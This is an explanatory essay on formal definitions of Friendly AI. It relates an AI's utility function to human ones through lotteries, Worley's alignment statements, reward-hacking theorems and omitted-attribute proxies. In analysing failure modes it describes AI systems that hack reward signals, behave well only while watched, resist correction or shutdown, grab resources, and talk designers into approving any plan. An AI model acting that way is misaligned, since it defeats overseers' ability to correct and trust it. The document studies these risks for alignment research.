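# Defining Friendly AI by a formula that links an AI's utility function to those of living humans

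## Friendly AI written as a formula

Friendly AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence, far more capable than any human, whose goals are good for people. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term in 2001 at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Later writers have used it loosely, for any AI that does more good than harm, and strictly, for an AI whose goals have an exact relation to human goals. In the strict sense, one mathematical function describes the AI's goals, a separate function describes each living person's goals, and a formula specifies how the AI's function depends on the others. Several such formulas exist, but researchers have not agreed on one.

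### The term and its rival definitions

Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *“Friendly AI” appears at last!* on 18 April that a first version of his long paper on the subject was circulating for comment. The finished paper, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), came out in June. It applied the term to AI systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. Its glossary also used the term for the field of study, for an AI designed to be Friendly, and for an AI that is currently Friendly. An AI designed to be Friendly may still be unfriendly if the design contains a mistake. A shorter introduction, KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), required only that actions be "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity".

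Yudkowsky was considering machines that improve themselves well past the human level, so he ruled out safeguards that depend on the AI being unintelligent or misinformed. Safety then depends entirely on the AI's goals. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) explain that a harmless-sounding goal is no protection, because almost any final goal gives a machine reason to acquire resources. For example, a superintelligence built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, would have a use for the resources that people need to live.

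By 2012 the meaning of "Friendly AI" had drifted. A forum post, *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, compared the definitions then in print ("tabooing" a word means saying what one means without using it). Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had described Friendly AI as AI "designed to be of low risk". *Intelligence explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) had described it, as quoted in the post, as "an AI with a stable, desirable utility function". According to the post, neither paper seemed to keep to its own definition. The post said the first paper made better sense if the term meant an AI with a safe utility function, and the second if it meant something narrower, an AI whose utility function is, or comes close to, an ideal extrapolation of human values.

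These definitions cover different machines. A system that only answers questions might be low in risk without containing humanity's values, and a flawed extrapolation of those values might still turn out well for people. The post warned that a writer could win agreement for the broad sense, which nobody opposes, and then proceed as if readers had agreed to the narrow design. One commenter separated the issue into five questions: whether creating a given AI leads to good consequences, how far the AI has a utility function at all, how to define humanity's utility function, how closely the AI's function approximates it, and whether the AI's function is stable. Muehlhauser replied that people may never make sense of combining and extrapolating human values. Friendly AI would then be impossible if there were no other route to a beneficial superintelligence.

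Two years later, Muehlhauser and Bostrom had settled on the narrow sense and wrote about encoding human "(or at least humane)" values into an AI's utility function. The field has since mostly changed its name. In *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky (2015) uses the title phrase for the whole subject and lists "Friendly AI" among its other names.

### Why refer to human minds instead of listing rules

The obvious alternative to a formula is a list of rules, such as the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's 1940s fiction. These forbid a robot to injure a human, then require it to obey humans, then to protect itself. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky dismissed the laws as a literary device, and three years later he gave a more general argument against such lists.

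In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) writes what a person values as a sum of components, U(x) = U_1(x) + U_2(x) + U_3(x) + ..., one for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. Suppose that ten commandments transfer rough copies of ten components, V_1 to V_10, into the AI. V_1 will differ from U_1 in places, but the larger problem is that the AI completely disregards U_11 to U_245. His example is an AI that sacrifices people's liberty to keep them from harm.

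An invented example shows why the omission does so much harm. Suppose one future scores 9 for safety and 8 for liberty, and another scores 10 for safety and 0 for liberty. A person who values both rates the futures at 17 and 10. An AI with only safety on its list rates them at 9 and 10 and picks the second, even though it has judged safety correctly. The more options the AI can search, the more likely it is to find one that gains a little of a listed good by giving up all of an unlisted one.

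The figure of 245 is an illustration, not a count. The argument applies only when the list is the AI's entire objective and the missing goods compete with the listed ones. It does not apply to a rule that merely restrains an AI with some other goal, though somebody then has to define that goal. Yudkowsky's remaining objections do not depend on this argument. He argues that commandments make sense to a listener who already has human emotions, which an AI need not have, and that a programmer who writes down four great moral principles seldom provides for the possibility that they are wrong.

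In 2011, readers of the same forum tried the exercise in *The Friendly AI Game*, where some proposed utility functions and others explained how a superhuman AI could cause disaster by following them. An AI whose utility function covers only a small area would probably turn the rest of the universe into a factory for improving that area. An AI built to answer yes-or-no questions might convert the solar system into computing hardware to answer one of them, or alter people so that they ask easy ones. An AI limited to plans that its designer approves might happen to find a string of words that makes the designer approve anything. No number of these thought experiments can prove that every short objective fails, but they make it hard to trust one merely because nobody has yet found a flaw in it.

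The other approach is to have the code refer to the values in human minds instead of spelling them out. Yudkowsky's 2001 version did this by superposition. It represented a preference that humans share as a species as a set of clouds in the space of possible events, one for each person, each densest at the events that best satisfy that person's version of the preference. It then laid the clouds over one another. Selfish preferences spread out thinly because each centres on a different person, while altruistic ones overlap in the same region, and the AI was to be guided by the dense centre. This was meant to remove the influence of the programmer's own personality. By 2004 Yudkowsky had replaced superposition with coherent extrapolated volition, under which the AI acts on what people would largely agree in wanting if they knew more and had thought longer.

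This kind of reference covers U_11 and U_245 without anyone having to name them. The difficulty then becomes specifying in code which minds to consult, what to read in them, and how to combine the results.

### Utility functions and lotteries

The formula needs a way to write down what someone prefers. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that an agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. The word "expected" is there because most options are uncertain. A lottery is an option that yields different outcomes with stated probabilities, x_1 with probability p_1, x_2 with probability p_2 and so on, the probabilities adding up to 1. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities weighted by those probabilities:

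p_1 u(x_1) + p_2 u(x_2) + ... + p_k u(x_k)

Suppose that humanity consists of Ana, Ben and Chen, and that an AI can bring about P, Q or R or leave the status quo S in place. Their utilities are these:

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Q | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| R | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| S (status quo) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ana's column shows her attitude to risk as well as the order of her preferences. A lottery with a 0.6 chance of P and a 0.4 chance of S has an expected utility for her of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so she is indifferent between that gamble and getting Q for certain. If the chance of P were 0.7, she would prefer the gamble. Squaring her numbers to get 100, 36, 1 and 0 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the original gamble now has an expected utility of 60, against 36 for Q. The squared numbers therefore describe someone keener on risk than Ana.

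A positive affine transformation multiplies a utility function by a positive number a and adds a constant b. This changes the expected utility of every lottery from E to aE + b, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same. With a = 100 and b = 7, Ana's utilities become 1007 for P, 607 for Q, 107 for R and 7 for S. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.6 × 1007 + 0.4 × 7 = 607, still equal to Q's. Conversely, two utility functions that rank all lotteries the same way differ only by a positive affine transformation.

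The zero point and the size of the unit are therefore conventions, and setting S at 0 for all three people is a convenience. Ana's preferences do determine that the step from S to Q is 0.6 times the step from S to P. Deciding whether Ana's 10 is more than Ben's 9 requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's, which needs some basis beyond anyone's preferences.

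An outcome here is a whole course of events. As a commenter in *The Friendly AI Game* pointed out, decision theory usually assigns a single number to each possible future, without needing to add up utility moment by moment, which can give an infinite total over endless time. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* likewise concerns an AI whose utility function values states of affairs, not one that pursues a reward signal and may learn to hijack it.

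Attaching value to outcomes separates questions of value from questions of fact. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagines a planet whose inhabitants fight over which side of the road to drive on, although both parties want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller there needs to know the value placed on accidents. It can then find out which side is safer without being given a rule about left and right.

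### The general schema

Write u_i for the utility function of person i, U_A for that of the AI, and X for the set of outcomes over which all of them are defined. The population base is the set of beings whose utility functions enter the formula, numbered from 1 to n. The condition for Friendliness is then

U_A = F(u_1, ..., u_n), for all i in the population base, over the shared outcomes X.

F takes in whole functions and returns a whole function. It may look at more than the numbers in one row of the table, for instance at each person's best and worst outcomes. As it stands the schema excludes very little, since almost any AI satisfies it for some absurd choice of F. All the content lies in how one fills in the parts:

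- The relation itself. Even with a single human, "U_A matches u" could mean the same numbers, the same preferences or something weaker.
- The tolerance for error, since no real AI will match exactly.
- The aggregation rule F, which turns many people's utility functions into one ranking. It might add them up, or it might look for agreement or a bargain. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sees impossibility theorems from ethics as an obstacle to writing such a specification at all.
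- The population base: who belongs to it, and whether the AI fixes it once or recomputes it as people are born and die.
- The functions u_i. Somebody has to obtain them from actual people, whose psychology, as Yudkowsky concedes, does not run on utility functions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom the Future of Life Institute quotes, calls the values of the human race "very difficult to pin down" at best. A designer must also choose between people's present wishes and better-informed ones. Muehlhauser and Bostrom point out that a machine with the values of the ancient Greeks as its final goal would have shut out later moral progress, such as the prohibition of slavery.
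- The outcomes X, which refer to people and their surroundings, while the AI's own model of the world may divide things up quite differently.
- U_A, on the assumption that a real AI has a utility function to constrain.

Someone could grant every item and still deny that satisfying human preferences is all there is to acting well.

### Friendliness and obedience

An AI that satisfies the schema differs from an AI that obeys its operator. Suppose the operator is Ana. If she orders what she likes best, an obedient AI brings about P, and Ben ends up with 0, no better off than under the status quo. If she orders R by mistake, an obedient AI brings about R. An AI with U_A = u_Ana would correct the mistake and choose P, but it would still give Ben's utility no weight. The schema includes Ana as one member of the population base, regardless of who built the machine or holds the password. Yudkowsky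 argued in 2004 that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

A serious argument for obedience is that an operator can notice a bad result and give a new order. Yudkowsky replies that the wish to stop or replace an AI is itself a human wish, so an AI that correctly follows people's wishes will shut down or let something else replace it if people, on reflection, do not want it running. This reply is sound for the formula itself, but it gives no protection against an AI that has misread those wishes, which is when people would most want an off switch.

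### What unanimity settles

The least controversial requirement on F is the Pareto condition: if everyone prefers one option to another, the AI must too. In the example, everyone prefers both Q (6, 5 and 5) and R to S (three zeros), so the AI must not choose S, which leaves things as they are. The condition doesn't apply to P and S, because Ben is indifferent between them.

Ana, Ben and Chen are not unanimous about any two of the other three outcomes. Ana prefers P to Q, while Ben and Chen prefer Q to P. Ana also prefers both P and Q to R, and the other two disagree with her on both comparisons. Lotteries do not produce unanimity either. Ana prefers a lottery with probability p of P and 1 − p of R to Q only if 1 + 9p exceeds 6, so p must be above 5/9. Ben prefers the lottery only if 9(1 − p) exceeds 5, so p must be below 4/9. No value of p meets both conditions.

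The Pareto condition therefore rules out only S. Its advantage is that it does not require comparing one person's utility with another's, so multiplying Ben's column by 100 would not change any comparison above. But an AI that always chose P, which leaves Ben with nothing, would satisfy the condition as fully as one that chose Q or R.

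## What the formula could require when there is one human

The Pareto condition leaves so much undecided because Ana, Ben and Chen disagree. Suppose instead that humanity were a single agent H with one utility function, U_H. The aggregation rule F would have nothing to combine, and the condition for Friendliness would reduce to a relation between U_A and U_H. Several relations are candidates, but the simplest fail.

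In *Prioritization Consequences of "Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem"* (2018), the AI safety writer Gordon Worley described the aim as building AI systems that value what humans value and that people can believe do so. His formal treatment starts with relations between two utility functions and, after five numbered statements, reaches a relation between two minds that model each other.

### Equal numbers and larger numbers

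The obvious candidate is U_A = U_H. Worley objects that humanity may not have preferences consistent enough for U_H to exist, and that an AI will probably have preferences about things H is indifferent to, such as how it arranges its own code after modifying itself. The first objection counts against every formula that contains U_H. The objection about indifference is specific to equality, and no later formula accommodates it easily.

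Requiring U_A = U_H also rules out positive affine transformations of U_H, such as U_A = 100 U_H + 7, even though the AI would make the same choices under them. The useful part of the requirement is that the AI has the same preferences as the human.

Another candidate is U_A(x) ≥ U_H(x) for every x in X, so that the AI values everything at least as highly as H does. Worley rejects it because the two scales are not comparable. In his example, H rates x at 2 and y at 1, while the AI rates them at 4 and 3. Both prefer x, but the AI's rating of y is higher than H's rating of x, which he regards as an inversion. If x were the killing of one person and y the killing of ten, he would not want such numbers in a calculation that combined the two functions. The inversion depends only on where the AI's scale has its zero, since subtracting 2 from each of the AI's ratings turns U_A into U_H without changing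 what the AI would do.

The inequality is useless as a safeguard for the same reason. An AI that rates x at 0 and y at 5 violates the inequality at x, and it prefers y, the outcome with ten deaths. Adding 2 to both ratings gives 2 and 7, which satisfy the inequality, but the AI still prefers y.

### Preserving the order

A formula can avoid comparing numbers across agents by comparing their rankings. This is Worley's Statement 1. A is aligned with H over X if, for all x and y in X,

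U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

He explains that the AI must prefer whichever option H prefers, and may prefer either one if H has no preference. The formula does not match this explanation.

If U_H(x) = U_H(y), then U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) and U_H(y) ≤ U_H(x). The formula then gives U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y) and U_A(y) ≤ U_A(x), so U_A(x) = U_A(y). The AI must therefore be indifferent wherever H is, so it does not have the freedom over its own code that the explanation was meant to allow.

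The formula is also too weak. An AI with U_A(x) = 0 for every x satisfies Statement 1 whatever H wants, because the conclusion 0 ≤ 0 is always true. H may strongly prefer a flourishing world to an empty one, but this AI would have no reason to choose one over the other. Statement 1 holds exactly when U_A = g(U_H) for some function g that never decreases. The AI must therefore be indifferent between outcomes that H values equally, and if g is constant, it is indifferent between all outcomes.

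Nearly the same condition appears in machine learning. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compared pairs of reward functions, the scoring rules that guide a system as it learns by trial and error. They call one reward function a simplification of another if it keeps every tie, never reverses a preference, and turns at least one preference into a tie. Without the last requirement, this is Statement 1. They also define a looser relation, "unhackable", which requires only that the two functions never rank two policies (rules for choosing actions) in opposite orders. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes even this relation as "particularly strict". Yet a constant reward function is unhackable relative to every other function, so Skalse and colleagues treat constant functions as trivial and look for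 other cases.

Using strict inequalities excludes the constant function:

U_H(x) < U_H(y) implies U_A(x) < U_A(y).

Under the strict version, an AI that is indifferent to everything no longer passes if H prefers one thing to another. The strict version also requires nothing of the AI where H is indifferent, so it fits the explanation that Statement 1 did not fit.

### Why the order of sure outcomes is not enough

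Suppose H assigns utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0 to the best, middle and worst of three outcomes, while the AI assigns them 1, 0.7 and 0. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, so the strict condition holds. Now suppose the AI can choose between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 on both scales. H prefers the gamble, because 0.5 exceeds 0.4, and the AI prefers the middle outcome, because 0.7 exceeds 0.5. They disagree about every such gamble in which the chance of the best outcome is between 0.4 and 0.7.

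That AI is too cautious for H. An AI that rates the outcomes at 1, 0.1 and 0 also preserves H's order, but its mistakes are more dangerous. It would give up the middle outcome for a 0.2 chance of the best and a 0.8 chance of the worst, a gamble that H considers half as good as the middle outcome. The worst outcome could be human extinction. Almost every action of a real AI has uncertain results, so a condition that covers only sure outcomes restricts very few of its decisions.

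Squaring Ana's utilities showed that the order in which one agent ranks outcomes does not determine how that agent ranks gambles. Developers of language models face a similar problem, because they often train on data in which a person marks one of two answers to a prompt as better without recording by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no algorithm using only such marks can always select the model that the developer would most prefer. In their illustration, one model removes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes improvements worth 0.2 each on two other prompts. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, although its improvements total only 0.4. The proof concerns one developer's preferences, so the failure does not come from disagreement between people.

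To measure how strong preferences were, they asked five labelers how much money each improvement was worth, for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. Training on these amounts predicted other such amounts with about 56% less squared error than training on which answer won. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since the test used the same kind of number as the training data. The labelers also never had to pay the amounts they gave. The theorem does not depend on the experiment. It applies to comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and a developer who compared whole models, or gambles between them, would supply the missing information about how strong the preferences are.

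### What agreement on every lottery implies

The natural fix is to apply the strict condition to lotteries as well as sure outcomes. Whenever H gives lottery L a lower expected utility than lottery M, the AI must do the same. This forces the AI to have exactly H's preferences, even though the condition covers only pairs on which H has a preference.

A tie between two outcomes shows why. Suppose that the middle outcome comes in two versions, m and m′, which differ only in how the AI arranges its memory. H rates both at 0.4. The AI agrees with H about everything except m′, which it rates at 0.41. Given a choice between m for certain and a lottery that yields m′ with probability 0.99 and the worst outcome with probability 0.01, H values the lottery at 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and prefers m. The AI values it at 0.99 × 0.41 = 0.4059 and prefers the lottery. It would accept any risk of the worst outcome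 up to about 2.4% to get the memory layout it prefers.

A weaker preference for m′ would lower that figure but never bring it to zero. In general, let H be indifferent between L and M while the AI prefers M. Mix M with a small chance of something H likes less. H now prefers L, but if the chance is small enough, the AI still prefers the mixture. If L and M are already at the bottom of H's ranking, mix L with a small chance of something better instead. H then prefers the mixture, while the AI still prefers M if the chance is small enough. Therefore, unless H is indifferent between all outcomes, the AI must be indifferent wherever H is.

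The rest is algebra. Let b be H's best outcome and w its worst, with U_H(b) > U_H(w). For any outcome x, let

t = (U_H(x) − U_H(w)) / (U_H(b) − U_H(w)).

H is indifferent between x and a lottery that yields b with probability t and w with probability 1 − t. The AI must be indifferent between them too, so

U_A(x) = t U_A(b) + (1 − t) U_A(w).

Substituting for t gives

U_A(x) = a U_H(x) + c,

with a = (U_A(b) − U_A(w)) / (U_H(b) − U_H(w)) and c = U_A(w) − a U_H(w). H prefers b to w, so the AI does as well, and a is positive. U_A is a positive affine transformation of U_H.

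The AI's utility function must therefore again equal H's, apart from the choice of scale, and the AI is no longer free to have its own preferences about matters indifferent to H. An AI could keep a little of that freedom by using its own preferences only when two options have exactly the same expected utility for H. But exact ties are rare, and such an AI has no utility function in the ordinary sense. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists. One of them, continuity, requires that for any lottery ranked between a better and a worse one, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. Preferences used only to break ties violate this axiom. Harsanyi's theorem, which concerns sums of many people's utilities, also requires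 both sides to obey these axioms.

Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the weaker demand that two reward functions never conflict. Their argument compares each policy with mixtures of two others, one that is best by both functions and one that is worst by both. By the first function, the policy is as good as playing the best policy with probability α and the worst otherwise. By the second function, that probability is β. If α and β differ, a mixture with a probability halfway between them is better than the policy by one function and worse by the other. For the cautious AI above, α is 0.4 and β is 0.7, so the two functions conflict over a gamble with a 0.55 chance of the best outcome. Two reward functions that never conflict over any mixture must therefore rank everything alike, unless one of them is constant.

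No AI ever chooses among all possible lotteries, and with a limited list of options, its utility function can differ from the human's without the two ranking any options in opposite orders. The same paper gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the robot's reward covers only the attic and the bedroom. Across the eight possible sets of rooms, the owner and the robot never rank two sets in opposite orders, but they can once gambles are available. Cleaning the attic for certain is worth 1 to both. An even gamble between cleaning the bedroom and kitchen and cleaning the kitchen alone is worth 1.5 to the owner and 0.5 to the robot, so the owner prefers the gamble and the robot prefers the attic.

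Skalse and colleagues proved that some slack of this kind exists for any finite list of policies that are not all alike in how often they lead to each action in each state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs an extra condition: those frequencies must not all lie on a single line. Looking only at nearly optimal policies does not create slack, because that set still contains enough mixtures for the argument to work. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", since it counts conflicts an AI would never encounter. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover a solution to climate change that its reward function undervalues. These results do not show how much mismatch does harm in practice.

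The derivation also assumes that both agents assign the same probabilities. Worley's X contains "choices", which might be actions or outcomes, and the difference matters when H is misinformed. Suppose H wants to be healthy and prefers to drink from a bottle because H believes it contains medicine, but the AI knows it contains poison. The AI would have to hand over the bottle if the formula preserves H's ordering of actions, but not if it preserves H's ordering of outcomes.

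Conversely, an AI with U_A = U_H can still choose the worse of two plans because it is wrong about the facts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward function fixed and varies the model of how the world responds to actions. If policies may change over time, any two models that produce different rankings of the policies give opposite orders for at least one pair, unless one model makes all policies equally good.

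### Scoring the AI by the world it ranks best

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a looser criterion in 2023. It scores U_A by how good its top-ranked possible world is by human values. If x* is that world, the score of U_A is U_H(x*).

Judging an AI only by its top choice suits an AI powerful enough to bring about almost anything, since how it ranks outcomes it would never choose has little effect on anyone. It also removes the need to compare the AI's units of utility with H's. The score comes in degrees, so if one AI's favourite world is worth 0.9 to H and another's is worth 0.4, the criterion favours the first AI even though neither matches H exactly. Taylor also applies the idea to other minds, and expects intelligent aliens to be less aligned than humans but more aligned than an AI built without special care. That comparison depends on her assumption that evolutionary history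 shaped human values a good deal.

On the three outcomes above, both the cautious AI and the reckless one receive the full score of 1, since both rank H's best outcome highest. An AI that rates the best outcome at 1, the middle at 0 and the worst at 0.7 gets the same score, yet it would bring about the worst outcome if the best were unattainable. The criterion scores an AI by what it would do if it were all-powerful, so it overrates an AI that faces limits or risks. It also needs a rule for which world counts when several tie for best. An AI indifferent to everything ranks all worlds equally, so without such a rule its score could be anything from 0 to 1.

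One repair is to compute the score separately for every set of options the AI might face, including lotteries. An AI with the highest possible score on every pair of lotteries never chooses the one H likes less. It therefore satisfies the strict condition, and U_A is again an affine transformation of U_H. Taylor's original version is easier to satisfy because it tests only one choice. It still requires U_A and U_H to refer to the same worlds, which she considers hard to arrange when the AI's concepts differ from ours.

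A score can also go wrong by measuring changes instead of results. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) scores a rule of behaviour by the average improvement, according to some human value, over the steps the rule permits. In the paper's example, a car that always drives slowly stays safe and scores 0 for safety, while a car that drives fast when conditions are safe scores about −0.22. But a world that stays terrible would also score 0. Taylor's criterion avoids this problem by assigning a value to the AI's target world as a whole.

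### A match that people can check

Everything so far assumes that H and the AI have utility functions, and Worley doubts that either would. His Statement 2 uses preferences instead. It requires that if x ≼ y for H, then x ≼ y for the AI, where x ≼ y means "y is at least as good as x". Both faults of Statement 1 remain, and inconsistent humans create a further difficulty. If H prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z, an AI that follows H must either be indifferent among all three or give up consistent preferences of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the usual objection to circular preferences, the "money pump". Someone who trades x for y, y for z, and then z plus a small payment for x ends up with x again and less money.

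Statement 3 instead has the agents rank noemata, the objects of conscious thought, because Worley wanted a single kind of object to cover actions, beliefs and outcomes. The AI's ranking of noemata must follow H's. Thoughts are private, however, so H and the AI cannot rank the same ones. Statement 4 therefore uses the AI's own model of H. If the H in that model finds y at least as good as x, the AI must too. Worley notes that an AI could meet this requirement with a very crude model of H, and H would be unable to tell.

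Statement 5 adds that whenever H believes the AI finds y at least as good as x, H must also find y at least as good as x. It keeps the requirement on the AI, because otherwise an AI could pass by behaving well only while H was watching. Worley takes the two requirements together to mean that the AI must learn H's values and H must know enough about the AI to believe that it shares them.

The added demand is useful in practice, because a relation that nobody can verify does little to help people decide whether to switch an AI on. But the formula does not guarantee that the demand is met. It connects each agent's preferences to that agent's beliefs about the other, but does not require those beliefs to be true. Suppose that H prefers x to y. The AI wrongly believes that H prefers y, and so prefers y itself. H wrongly believes that the AI prefers x. Both parts of Statement 5 hold, although the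 AI wants the opposite of what H wants. To rule this out, the statement would have to require that both agents' beliefs about each other be accurate and that H have good evidence about the AI. Evidence is better treated as a separate condition, because an AI could be Friendly before anyone had confirmed it, and people could feel sure that an AI was Friendly when it was not.

The assumptions about consciousness are easier to dispute. Worley holds that any AI general enough to need aligning will be phenomenally conscious, by which he means that it experiences itself experiencing itself. By his account, a steam engine is phenomenally conscious if it has a governor that regulates its speed and another device that regulates the governor. Philosophers usually call a thing phenomenally conscious only if there is something it is like to be that thing, and nested regulators do not establish this.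 He also argues that a general AI without consciousness would need a separate subsystem for each of some 10^120 situations, far more hardware than the Earth could hold. This estimate depends on his premise that only conscious systems can model the world. A weather-forecasting program models the atmosphere without storing an answer for every possible day, and few people think it is conscious.

He also assumes that humanity can be treated as a single thinker, though he admits that it is unclear how far many people can form one conscious system. The requirement that each side model the other does not depend on any of this. If "noemata" simply means whatever internal representations each side uses to describe its options, Statements 4 and 5 apply equally well to a machine that experiences nothing.

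## What happens when the match is only approximate

An AI that agrees with H about every lottery must have a utility function equal to U_H apart from the choice of scale. No engineer will achieve that, because some human values will be missing from U_A, others will have the wrong weight, and any method of inferring preferences makes errors. A usable formula for Friendliness therefore needs a tolerance, and its maximum size depends on how much harm a small mismatch does once a powerful AI acts on it.

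### Leaving out something people value

A proxy is a utility function that stands in for the intended one because it is easier to write or measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit some of what a person values. In its model, a state of the world consists of L numbers, one for each attribute the human cares about, and the human's utility, U_H, rises whenever any attribute rises. Because resources are limited, a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives the AI a proxy that rises with J < L of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The AI changes the world gradually and eventually maximizes the proxy.

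If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were any higher, the AI could lower it and use the freed resources for an attribute that the proxy counts. This isn't necessarily a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable.

The main theorem gives a condition under which optimizing an incomplete proxy is disastrous. The condition is that, for every u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the human is compact, which here means that the set includes its own boundary and every attribute is bounded within it. If this holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, the AI eventually drives U_H down to u or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that an AI could pursue to the limit while U_H kept returning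 to u or better.

Suppose H values safety a and liberty b, with U_H = ln a + ln b and a + b = 10. The best division is a = b = 5, which gives U_H ≈ 3.22. Maximizing a proxy that counts only a means moving everything from b to a. U_H is about −2.30 at a = 9.99 and about −6.91 at a = 9.9999, and it falls without limit as b approaches zero.

We can check the theorem's condition using the logarithms of the attributes, x = ln a and y = ln b. Then U_H = x + y, and the resource limit is e^x + e^y ≤ 10, so neither x nor y can exceed ln 10, about 2.30. If U_H is at least u, neither can be below u − 2.30, so the set is compact.

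With U_H = a + b and the same budget, the condition fails if the attributes may take any value, positive or negative. The AI could raise a forever and lower b by the same amount, and U_H would stay at 10. The theorem therefore depends on diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give as a sufficient condition that, as an attribute grows, the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it never increases and shrinks towards zero. They add two technical assumptions, that U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute and that C never becomes too flat.

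The proxy can look good at first. U_H starts at 2.77, when a = 2 and b = 8. It climbs to 3.22 as a reaches 5, returns to 2.77 at a = 8, and then drops below its starting value. A person who watched only the first half would conclude that the proxy worked.

Lower limits on the attributes matter as much as omissions from the proxy. If b could not fall below 1, the AI would stop at a = 9 with U_H at 2.20, which is worse than an even division but better than many starting points. The paper's example is a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A proxy that counts only revenue and engagement is highest when those two are each about 7.07 and the others are zero. The total is then 14.1, a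 substantial but limited loss. The theorem makes Yudkowsky's argument against lists of commandments precise, but it predicts unlimited harm only where outcomes can get arbitrarily bad.

### Correcting the proxy along the way

One remedy is to forbid the AI to alter any omitted attribute. The proxy can then be U_H itself with the omitted attributes held at their current values, so every gain in the proxy is an equal gain for the human. If b stays at 8 and a starts at 1, the AI can use the one spare unit of resources to raise a to 2, which increases U_H from 2.08 to 2.77, and must then stop. This remedy is difficult to apply because the AI has to preserve attributes that nobody has listed.

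People can also revise the proxy as they see the results. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human can replace the proxy or switch the AI off at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because the AI might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one before the first check. In the worst case, the human can do no better than switch the AI off immediately.

They therefore assume an efficient AI, which lowers omitted attributes only to free resources for listed ones. The human lists the J attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. Close to the current state, any efficient gain in this proxy raises U_H. The human can keep updating the list, and each update is guaranteed to raise U_H until the J + 1 most valuable attributes yield equal utility per unit of resources. If U is concave and C is convex, the human can reach the best possible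 state by combining these updates with the ban on altering omitted attributes.

In the example, an extra unit of a is worth about 1/2 at a = 2, and an extra unit of b about 1/8, so the human lists a. If a rises by 1 between checks, the human can stop the AI at the optimum of 5. If it rises by 7, the AI takes a from 2 to 9, and U_H falls from 2.77 to 2.20 before the next check. The guarantee therefore holds only if the AI changes the world slowly compared with human reactions and lets people change its goal. The second condition doesn't help define Friendliness, because whether a superhuman AI would accept correction is part of what the formula was supposed to settle.

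### Proxies that never reverse a preference

A stricter approach is to look for a proxy that is safe however hard the AI pursues it. The proxy in an unhackable pair of reward functions has this property, but by the argument from mixtures of policies, only trivial pairs are unhackable.

In that argument, the AI can pick a policy at random and stick to it, so the argument does not carry over directly to stationary policies, which choose each action based only on the current state. For example, tossing a coin once to decide which way to walk down a hallway is different from tossing it at every step. Skalse and colleagues prove the result for stationary policies by using visit counts, the expected number of times that a policy takes each action in each state, with later times counting for less. A policy's value is the sum of these counts multiplied by the rewards, so it is a linear function of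 the counts. If the visit counts of the available policies fill a region with some volume, and two linear functions rise in different directions, some small step within the region raises one and lowers the other. The only exceptions are when both functions rise in the same direction or one is constant.

When the AI can choose only from a finite list of policies, the match can be somewhat inexact, as with the robot that must either clean a room or leave it dirty. As an informal rule, the rooms a proxy omits must together matter no more than any single room it rewards. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are equally valuable, rewarding only the attic fails because the robot then prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. Rough weights can fail too. A proxy that gives 1 for each room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3,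 the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although the two are worth only 2.5 together.

The room for approximation can be very small. Skalse and colleagues analyzed an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies. For each of those 12 rankings, a simplified reward can tie only one particular pair of policies without tying all four.

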